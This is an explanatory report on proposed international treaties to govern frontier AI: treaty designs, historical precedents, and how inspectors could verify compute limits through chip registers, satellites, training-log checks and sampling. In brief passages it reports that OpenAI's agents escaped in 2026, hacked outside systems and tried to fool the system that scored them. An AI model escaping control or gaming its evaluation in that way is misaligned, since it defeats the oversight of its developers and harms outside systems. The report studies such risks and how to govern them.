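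Governments can sometimes settle differences like these with a package deal. Under the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, countries without such weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for a right to peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks. China and India joined the Montreal Protocol only after richer countries agreed in 1990 to help pay for replacing the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. An AI treaty could similarly combine safety duties with access to computing power and to trustworthy testing.

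This disagreement explains the vagueness of the New Delhi declaration better than the absence of a treaty. Very few countries build frontier models, and they could agree on a safety rule without first settling how countries such as Bangladesh get affordable AI.

### Years for a treaty, months for a model

The Council of Europe began studying an AI treaty in 2019 and adopted one in 2024, but the treaty had still not taken effect in December 2026. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 by November. People might hardly use today's models by the time a treaty about them took effect.

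Older treaties also took many years to negotiate and bring into force. Governments negotiated the Law of the Sea Convention from 1973 to 1982, and it did not enter into force until 1994. The Chemical Weapons Convention took more than a decade to negotiate and another four years after signature to enter into force.

Powerful governments can conclude a treaty quickly when they want one. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had discussed a nuclear test ban since 1958 without agreeing. In July 1963 their negotiators finished a text in Moscow in less than two weeks, and the treaty entered into force that October. The negotiators made agreement easier by leaving out underground tests, which were the hardest to check.

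Drafters can also keep the parts that will go out of date fastest out of the main text. Under the Montreal Protocol, the parties can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, and the new limits bind all of them without their having to ratify again. An AI treaty could update compute thresholds and required tests the same way. It would need a technical body that worked much faster than the Network, which took twenty months to produce its first guidance on testing.

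### Vetoes and secrets

When every government has to agree, the least willing one largely determines the text. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that the UN's consensus process could reduce an AI agreement to the lowest common denominator. Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) predicted that the New Delhi summit would probably fail to produce a meaningful agreement because it was too crowded, and it did fail. Smaller groups avoid some of this trouble, but the Paris Declaration, backed by only nine governments, is also vague. Governments can also get around a veto by voting or negotiating elsewhere, as some may now do on autonomous weapons, but this does not help much when the objector is one of the countries that most need to be bound by the rule.

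Military secrecy is harder to overcome. Armed forces want frontier models for intelligence and cyber operations, and do not want rivals to know what the models can do. Trump's executive order of June 2026 provides for classified benchmarking of AI models, according to AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). If the American test for a dangerous model is secret, the United States can hardly ask China to use the same one.

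The same order encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure 30 days of access before release, down from 90 days in earlier drafts, as Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported. That September, a coalition of groups asked the administration to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that Congress needed to see the framework to write its own rules. Foreign governments would also need to see it if they wanted a compatible system.

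In their nuclear arms control treaties, Washington and Moscow told each other how many missiles they had and where, without revealing how the warheads worked. AI developers could perhaps similarly disclose that a model had exceeded a limit without explaining how they built it, although checking such a claim would be harder than counting missiles.

Companies hold most of the information governments would need to regulate frontier AI. In September 2026, the New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Foreign governments could not have acted on those warnings because they had never heard them. Regulators also have far less money than AI companies. Britain gave its AI institute £100 million over two years, which Wilkinson and colleagues say is less than major AI developers spend in a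 week.

Companies have good reason to guard some of this information, because a full description of a model would help competitors and thieves. But governments can require disclosure by law, as the EU does. Chemical companies accept international inspections of their plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has rules to protect trade secrets. Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that China could accept outside access to its developers' model weights and training methods, so negotiators would probably need a less intrusive way to check compliance.

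### Does it take a disaster?

Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that rapid progress may become possible only after an AI crisis, when the consequences of doing nothing are too serious. They studied the 2008 financial crash, the WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19 in detail, and also discuss Chernobyl. Because all these cases are crises, they cannot show whether governments also make treaties without one. The table below adds some agreements that did not follow a disaster.

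| Agreement | What came before it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | No disaster in space | Binding ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, in force about 16 months after the first drafts |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Scientific warnings, then the discovery of the ozone hole | Binding limits two and a half years after the framework convention |
| Blinding lasers protocol, 1995 | No use in battle | Binding ban |
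| Nuclear accident notification convention, 1986 | Chernobyl | Binding duty to warn other countries, adopted five months after the accident |
| Basel III banking standards, 2010 | Financial crash of 2008 | Not binding until national governments write them into law |
| Pandemic Agreement, 2025 | COVID-19 | A treaty more than five years after the outbreak, with important parts missing or non-binding |

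Governments can agree on a binding rule without a disaster first. They banned nuclear weapons in orbit and blinding lasers before either had hurt anyone. But they gave up fairly little, because no major power depended on those weapons. The Montreal Protocol is a better precedent for AI because it imposed real costs on a large industry. That industry could develop substitutes for the chemicals, however, whereas a country that gave up its lead in AI would have nothing to replace it.

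A disaster would not necessarily lead governments to agree on a binding rule either. In May 2017, WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's health service £92 million. It led to reforms in Britain but very little international governance. COVID-19 killed more than 7 million people by the official count, yet governments competed for vaccines and argued about who was to blame.

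Wilkinson and colleagues think a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules when the problem is undeniable, it hurts all the major powers equally, people trust the experts involved, and suitable institutions already exist. An AI disaster could easily hurt one major power more than the others. If an American model shut down hospitals in Shanghai, many people in China would blame the United States instead of seeing a danger that both countries share.

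Within five months of the 2026 break-ins, governments and companies had produced the Call for Control, the White House Accord, the Paris Declaration and a promise by the United States and China to set up a channel for incidents, none of them binding. Politicians clearly paid attention, but nobody died and few organisations suffered, so governments faced little pressure to agree on binding rules. A larger accident might change that, but waiting for one is dangerous because people might not be able to regain control of a more capable system.

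Chernobyl is the best evidence for the crisis argument, and it also shows the value of preparation. Workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation before Moscow announced the accident. Similarly, Hugging Face found OpenAI's agents before OpenAI told it about them. Five months after Chernobyl, governments adopted a convention that requires countries to warn one another of such accidents, and both superpowers signed it. They could act that quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on reporting nuclear accidents in 1985, the year before the explosion.

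## What would a treaty contain, and could compliance be checked?

A treaty on frontier AI would have to specify what it forbids, who enforces it and how to detect cheating. Existing proposals differ a lot on the first two points. For the third, most rely on the fact that frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips, which are expensive, come from a few factories and use a lot of electricity. With today's methods, inspectors could probably check a large data centre that its government had declared, but they might well miss a smaller one that a government was hiding.

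| Design | What it would forbid | Who would enforce it | Who would have to join |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN framework convention | Little at first; later protocols would add limits | National governments, perhaps with a new UN body | As many states as possible |
| Agency modelled on the IAEA | Whatever its founding treaty or national laws forbid | Inspectors report, governments punish | States with frontier developers or large data centres |
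| Red lines | Particular uses and behaviours, such as AI control of a nuclear launch | Undecided | All states, above all the military powers |
| Conditional treaty | Further development once the danger passes an agreed point | AI safety institutes judge, states pause the developers | At least the United States and China |
| Ban on superintelligence | Training above a compute limit, and research towards superintelligence | A council led by the United States and China | Both of them first, then nearly everyone |

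Interest in treaties grew in September 2026, after leaders of AI companies warned about the technology they were building. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) argued that these warnings make international legal efforts to regulate AI urgent.

### A framework convention

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly on 26 September that governments should consider a "UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". He wanted rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they misbehave. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he thought it was too late to ask for a halt, given the rivalry between the superpowers and the money at stake.

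Balakrishnan also suggested a new institution to set common technical standards, and named the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and the IAEA as models. The ITU helps governments agree on matters such as radio frequencies but does not carry out inspections, whereas the IAEA sends inspectors into nuclear plants. A government could therefore support Singapore's idea while expecting a body like the ITU, with no power to inspect.

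The range of issues AI raises is a reason to start with a framework treaty. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) notes that AI can threaten human rights, disrupt international relations and affect peace and security, and a single detailed treaty could hardly cover all of that. Under the *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, proposed by the Canadian think tank CIGI, states would first agree on shared aims and a way of making decisions. They would then add protocols on the most urgent issues, including one on global risks to public safety and security.

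The danger is that governments never agree on the protocols, or that the countries that matter most don't join them. Governments adopted the UN climate convention in 1992 but took five more years to agree on a protocol with binding targets, and the United States never ratified that protocol. A framework convention on AI would be much more useful if governments negotiated the safety protocol alongside it and opened both for signature on the same day.

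### An agency modelled on the IAEA

In 2023, António Guterres supported the idea of an AI agency similar to the IAEA, according to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). The institution in the Call for Control would have some of the same functions. In July 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed a looser body, a US-led forum of governments and independent experts. In *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Hall called this better than leaving every country to improvise, but wanted an international agency, arguing that AI is too important to leave to a few companies or powerful states.

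*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes starting with national laws. Developers would assess a model's risks and get approval in advance, data centres would report how customers use them, and regulators could hold back a release. An International AI Agency would then harmonise and monitor these national systems. This is practical because a small agency could concentrate on whether national regulators were doing their jobs. But the agency would have little to monitor in a country without such a law, and the United States has no federal one.

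Governments could set up an AI agency before a treaty requires inspections. The agency could learn how to inspect data centres by starting with those whose governments invited it. Governments similarly founded the IAEA in 1957, more than a decade before the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) gave it its best-known task, as If Anyone Builds It's *Article III* points out.

### Red lines

A red line is a ban on a particular use or behaviour of AI, whatever the size of the model. In September 2025 more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Their examples include bans on using AI to launch nuclear weapons or carry out mass surveillance, according to *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It’s Too Late* (Jackson, 2025). Blog Watch's *AI red lines* also lists AI that copies itself without human permission and cyber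 agents that nobody controls.

The organisers wanted governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, according to Gizmodo's *AI Experts Urgently Call on Governments to Think About Maybe Doing Something*. As of 6 December, governments had reached no such agreement. The closest they had come was Biden and Xi's non-binding Lima statement on nuclear weapons.

Red lines are easy to explain to voters, and a government can accept one without slowing its AI industry. But compliance is hard to check. No inspector can look at a missile force and confirm that a human will make the final decision. Drafters would also have to say whether an accident counts as a breach. If only deliberate acts counted, a ban on uncontrolled cyber agents would not have covered the OpenAI and Anthropic break-ins of 2026.

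### Agreeing in advance when to brake

Some proposals would let AI development continue until the danger reaches an agreed level. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) recommend such a treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Developers that train models above a compute threshold would accept audits of their models, security and management. A network of AI safety institutes could call for a pause if it found the risk unacceptable. States would be responsible for carrying out the pause, and the parties would have to include the United States and China, according to *New AI safety treaty paper out*.

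This should appeal to leaders who doubt that AI is dangerous, because if they are right, the pause will never happen. But it relies heavily on the institutes, and the existing Network would need far more power and independence before it could tell OpenAI or DeepSeek to stop.

Shlomit Wagman, who used to chair the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, the international body against money laundering, assumes that the U.S. and China will never trust each other. In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes that they agree on early warning signs and on which steps in AI development would slow or pause when those signs appear. The signs could include AI doing a fast-growing share of AI research, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests, or an unusual jump in a developer's use of compute. The two governments would not need to share any values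 beyond a wish to avoid catastrophe. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating detectable and harmful enough to the cheater that each side is better off complying.

Some of these signs are much easier for a rival to see than others. A jump in compute shows up in chip orders and electricity use, but only the company knows how much of its research is done by AI. One sign has arguably appeared already, since OpenAI's escaped agents were looking for a way to fool the system that scored them. A pact signed now might therefore have to slow AI development from the start, which would make it harder to sign.

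Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. This holds if leaders fear a catastrophe enough, as Roussel and colleagues showed with their game-theory model. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that others can verify, report and independently audit. Rules about process are attractive because an auditor can establish whether a developer got approval before a training run far more easily than whether the resulting model is safe.

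### A draft treaty banning superintelligence

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that believes superintelligence (here in the narrower sense of AI far more capable than humans) would probably kill everyone if companies built it with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the articles of a treaty, with a commentary on each.

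Since nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would need, the draft sets cautious limits:

- States would ban training runs above 10^24 operations.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and could use only techniques on an approved list.
- Further training of models that already exist could not exceed 10^23 operations.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility.
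- States would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to verify.

These limits are severe enough to stop anyone from training another model like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about 4×10^24 operations, although people could keep using existing models. People who agree on the aim can disagree widely about the limit. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) also calls for a ban, but an earlier plan that Miotti co-wrote set the limit at 10^27, a thousand times higher.

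The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council, and every new decision would need both of them to agree. A technical body would do the daily work. Its head could lower the compute limits at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. This is a sensible arrangement, because AI develops faster than treaties can be changed. The provision for challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspicious site, is weaker because the Council must approve them. If that approval also needs consensus, each power can apparently block an inspection of itself. The draft compensates by supporting each country's own intelligence gathering.

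Countries outside the treaty would get no AI chips or equipment to make them. Violators would face sanctions and visa bans, and if these failed, members could act to disrupt their projects. Scher and colleagues expect that nearly all other states would join if the two powers did, which is plausible because the chips and equipment come from so few suppliers.

Whether the ban is justified depends mostly on how likely a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable, and cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from top AI conferences put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. Someone who puts the chance at one in ten thousand will mainly see the ban's drawbacks, which include lost medical and scientific benefits and a halt that could last decades.

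Another objection is that a state that tracks chips and interviews researchers could abuse those powers. Scher and colleagues reply that if a private company built a controllable superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. That comparison is fair if superintelligence is near, but less reassuring if it is far away, because the surveillance would begin immediately. The treaty's promoters admit that governments are not yet willing to adopt it in full, and the draft includes a staged version that starts with transparency measures.

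### Lessons from nuclear, chemical and ozone treaties

In *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026), Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, a former head of the body that enforces the chemical weapons ban, are hopeful because governments have managed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases. The older treaties are useful models, though each falls short in an important way.

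AI treaties are usually compared to the nuclear system because AI chips resemble enriched uranium. Both are hard to make and needed in large amounts, uranium for a weapon and chips for a frontier model. IAEA inspectors track declared material through each facility and also use visits, remote cameras, environmental samples and satellite images. However, enriched uranium has few uses, while the same chip can train a forbidden model or answer a hospital's emails. Processing uranium also leaves particles that inspectors can collect with cotton swabs, but computation leaves no similar trace.

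The NPT also let five states keep their nuclear weapons and does not oblige them to accept the full inspections that other members undergo. But an AI treaty would have to bind the strongest states first. Inspectors can also miss violations at sites they don't visit. Iraq was an NPT member with regular IAEA inspections in the 1980s, yet it ran a secret weapons programme at sites it had not declared. After the Gulf War of 1991 exposed the programme, governments gave the agency wider rights to inspect beyond declared sites.

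The Chemical Weapons Convention fits better in some ways. It applies the same ban to every member and covers private companies as well as governments. Any member can demand a challenge inspection, which goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote to stop it, so the accused state cannot veto it. However, no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years, probably because a search that found nothing would embarrass the member that asked for it. Syria used chemical weapons again after joining in 2013. Dangerous chemicals are also easier to list than a model's dangerous abilities.

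Under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, members restricted trade in the banned chemicals with countries that stayed out, which gave those countries a strong reason to join. Chip suppliers could similarly restrict sales to countries that stay out of an AI treaty. Governments mostly report their own figures under the Montreal Protocol, but scientists can check them by measuring gases in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists announced that emissions of a banned gas, CFC-11, were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again once the source was known. Air samples can't reveal illegal AI training, so an AI treaty would need inspectors.

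### How large is a forbidden training run?

Suppose a treaty bans unapproved training runs of 10^26 operations or more, the level at which South Korea's strictest duties begin. Inspectors would want to know how large a project they are looking for.

An H100 can perform up to 989 trillion operations a second in a common number format. It spends much of its time waiting for data, so we assume it sustains 400 trillion, or 4×10^14. A 100-day run lasts 8.64 million seconds.

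- One chip performs 4×10^14 × 8.64×10^6, or about 3.5×10^21 operations.
- The run therefore needs 10^26 ÷ (3.456×10^21), or about 29,000 chips.

The chips would draw about 29 megawatts around the clock, at about one megawatt per thousand chips. That is the power used by more than 20,000 American homes, and it would be difficult to hide. But a violator could use fewer than 10,000 chips by spreading the work over 300 days, and fewer still with newer chips, which each do more work.

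The MIRI draft is demanding because, by the same calculation, a training run at its limit of 10^24 operations needs only about 290 of these chips for 100 days.

### Finding and counting the chips

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals and divide compliance checking into three parts: tracking new chips, finding existing ones, and making sure known chips aren't used for anything forbidden. They think finding hidden chips is the hardest part.

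A chip register would record each AI chip's serial number, owner and location when it leaves the factory. Owners would report every chip they sold, moved or scrapped, and inspectors would compare the register with the chips they found in the racks. New chips are fairly easy to include because few companies make the processors and memory. If a factory refused to cooperate, the other parties to the treaty could stop supplying it with equipment.

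Chips already in use are harder to trace. Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China without naming owners, and the remainder belonged to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that better tracing would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for, enough for more than thirty training runs using 29,000 chips each.

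Satellites can help find data centres without the other country's permission. Large ones can be recognised by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s needs large cooling towers or chillers on a building that would not normally have them. But at 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, a program that examined images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies can probably do better than public researchers.

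Electricity records are another clue, because most offices use less power at night and a training run does not. But aluminium smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock, so inspectors can use a steady load to choose which sites to check, but not to confirm that a site is training AI. They also need the electricity company to hand over its records, and the government under suspicion may own that company.

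Inspectors then have to visit the sites. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates visits to data centres, chip factories and storage sites as possible today, though they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Video can save some travel. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes remote walkthroughs in which the auditor directs the camera, so the owner cannot choose which parts of the building to show. It also proposes audits of how much computing power cloud companies provide to each customer. These audits matter because a developer might rent its 29,000 chips from several companies and own none.

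### Checking what the chips did

Inspectors can know where a chip is without knowing what it has been computing. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after an early language model, proposed a method for finding out, and later work still builds on it.

Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights in its memory for an inspector to retrieve later. The developer would keep a log of every training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the model saved along the way. An inspector would take a snapshot from a chip and ask the developer which run it came from. If no logged run matched, the chip had been doing something undeclared. Shavit also proposed tracking the chip supply, because inspectors can't check chips they don't know about.

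The log could be false, so inspectors would test it. They could pick a short stretch of training between two saved copies of the model, repeat it and see whether they got the same result. If a run had a thousand stretches, repeating ten of them would use about 1% of the original compute. The developer would not know in advance which ten they would pick. Different chips round numbers slightly differently, so the results would rarely match exactly, and the two sides would have to agree on how much difference to allow.

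In 2023 this was a research proposal, and it mostly still is. The chips need firmware that their owner cannot alter, and a government with the chips in its own building would have years to try. Two rival states would also have to trust the same chip, although one of them may have designed it. Later research has looked for ways to avoid relying on a chip that both sides trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording, from the outside, the data that enters and leaves a group of chips, as raw evidence for later checks. The method is not meant to find undeclared chips. Until such devices are ready, Scher and colleagues would give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips, and if doubts remained, chips could be switched off.

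Researchers' activities could also provide evidence of a violation, because few people can build a frontier model. Scher and colleagues put the number with relevant research skills in the thousands or tens of thousands. According to If Anyone Builds It's *Article IX*, David Luan, who led an Amazon AI laboratory, estimated in 2025 that fewer than 150 people could be trusted with a huge compute budget to develop a frontier model. If several dozen of these people stopped publishing and moved to the same remote town, an intelligence agency would probably notice.

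Inspectors could interview researchers in private, and whistleblowers could report activity that satellites can't detect. Whistleblowers would need effective protection. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician who revealed details of Israel's nuclear programme to a British newspaper in 1986, spent 18 years in prison. Whistleblower channels like those in the Paris Declaration would help in France or Canada, but few Chinese engineers would risk using one.

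### How many chips would inspectors have to check?

Inspectors could check a random sample of chips, since nobody could examine millions. Suppose 1% of registered chips are secretly being used for a forbidden run, and inspectors choose 300 at random. Each chosen chip has a 99% chance of not being used for the run, so the chance that none of the 300 are is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The inspectors therefore have about a 95% chance of finding at least one that is. When the total number of chips is large, this chance hardly depends on it.

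The number of chips inspectors must check depends on the share that are hidden. If the 29,000 chips in the earlier example were hidden among all 20.2 million frontier chips, they would make up only 0.14%, and inspectors would have to check about 2,100 for the same chance of success, which is still feasible.

Two assumptions matter more. One is that every chip is registered. If the forbidden run uses unregistered chips, inspectors cannot catch it this way, however many registered chips they examine.

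The other is that each check gives the right answer. If a check detects a violating chip only 80% of the time, the chance of finding at least one violation drops from 95% to 91%, which is tolerable. False alarms are a bigger problem. If a check wrongly flags one compliant chip in a hundred, 300 checks will produce about three false alarms, as many as the real violations they can be expected to find. Three false accusations could wreck a treaty between two governments that distrust each other, so inspectors would need to run a second, more careful test before accusing anyone.

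### Ways to cheat

**Secret sites.** Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a government actively concealing a data centre could hide one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end would be difficult. The run in the worked example falls inside that range. The government could put the cooling underground, build next to a smelter and buy chips through front companies. It would also have to keep the builders, electricians and engineers quiet for years, which is why whistleblowers matter so much.

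**Better algorithms.** Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, a model that takes 29,000 chips today would take about 9,600 next year, 3,200 the year after and 1,100 in three years, when its cooling equipment would look like a supermarket's. Governments could lower the limit every year, but they would then have to monitor more and more universities and ordinary companies. To avoid this, MIRI proposes restricting the research that produces better algorithms, which is the most controversial part of its draft.

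**Spread-out training.** A developer could divide a run among many small sites connected by the internet. In groups of 16, 29,000 chips would take about 1,800 sites, while a run of 290 chips, the MIRI limit, would take only about 18. The draft treats chips that work together as one cluster, wherever they are, so splitting a run this way would be illegal, but inspectors would still have to discover that the sites were connected. Slow links between sites make such training inefficient today, but researchers are working to improve it for legitimate reasons.

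**Compute after training.** Developers get better results by training a finished model further or letting it work longer on each problem, and limits on the first training run cover neither. Under the MIRI draft, an unmonitored group of 16 chips would need about five years to reach the main limit of 10^24 operations, but only about six months to reach the limit for further training of an existing model. Limiting how much a company may use a model would be far more intrusive, because inspectors would have to distinguish dangerous work from millions of customers' ordinary requests.

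Someone who steals a model's weights does not need to train anything. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, is a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. It would also just about fit in the memory of 16 H100s, so a small unmonitored cluster could run it. Once a model exists, security and control of copies matter more than any limit on training. This is the best argument for stopping development before a dangerous model exists.

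A training log contains most of what a competitor would want to know, so inspections could expose commercial secrets. To reduce that risk, developers can store snapshots of the model's weights as codes that reveal nothing about the weights unless an inspector compares them with a particular log. Inspectors could also repeat parts of a training run on a sealed computer in the developer's building. Engineers have yet to prove that such a system can both protect secrets and catch cheating. Military projects would be even harder to inspect.

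### What governments could start now

| Method | What it can show | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Sites above about 10 megawatts | Works now |
| Electricity records | Large, steady users of power | Works now if the electricity company cooperates |
| Register of new chips | Who should have which chips, and where | Could start now; older chips would take longer |
| Visits and video walkthroughs | Whether the registered chips are there | Works now, but needs many inspectors |
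| Audits of cloud companies | Who rented large amounts of compute | New, but possible with existing tools |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret sites and projects | Works now, unpredictably |
| Repeating parts of a logged run | Whether a declared run was what the developer said | Possible in a cooperative laboratory; not proven between rivals |
| Devices that record network traffic | What entered and left a known group of chips | Research stage |
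| Records on the chips themselves | What each chip was doing | Probably years away, because new chips would have to replace old ones |

Governments could check compliance with a rule about very large declared data centres fairly soon, but could check a rule about what each chip computes only later. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an assessment that the most thorough kind of AI audit, which would use short-notice visits and continuous monitoring to catch deception, is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". Waiting for such audits would be a mistake, because the number of unregistered chips grows every year.

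The US government already wants to know whether the chips it allows companies to export stay where they are supposed to be. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* suggests using checks on exported chips to test methods for a later treaty. Export checks only let the seller inspect the buyer, whereas under a treaty Chinese inspectors would also have to count chips in Texas. The United States accepted similar inspections under a treaty on medium-range missiles, though American officials may find Chinese inspections hard to imagine. From 1988, Soviet inspectors lived near a rocket plant in Magna, Utah, and watched what left its gates, while Americans did the same at a plant in Votkinsk.
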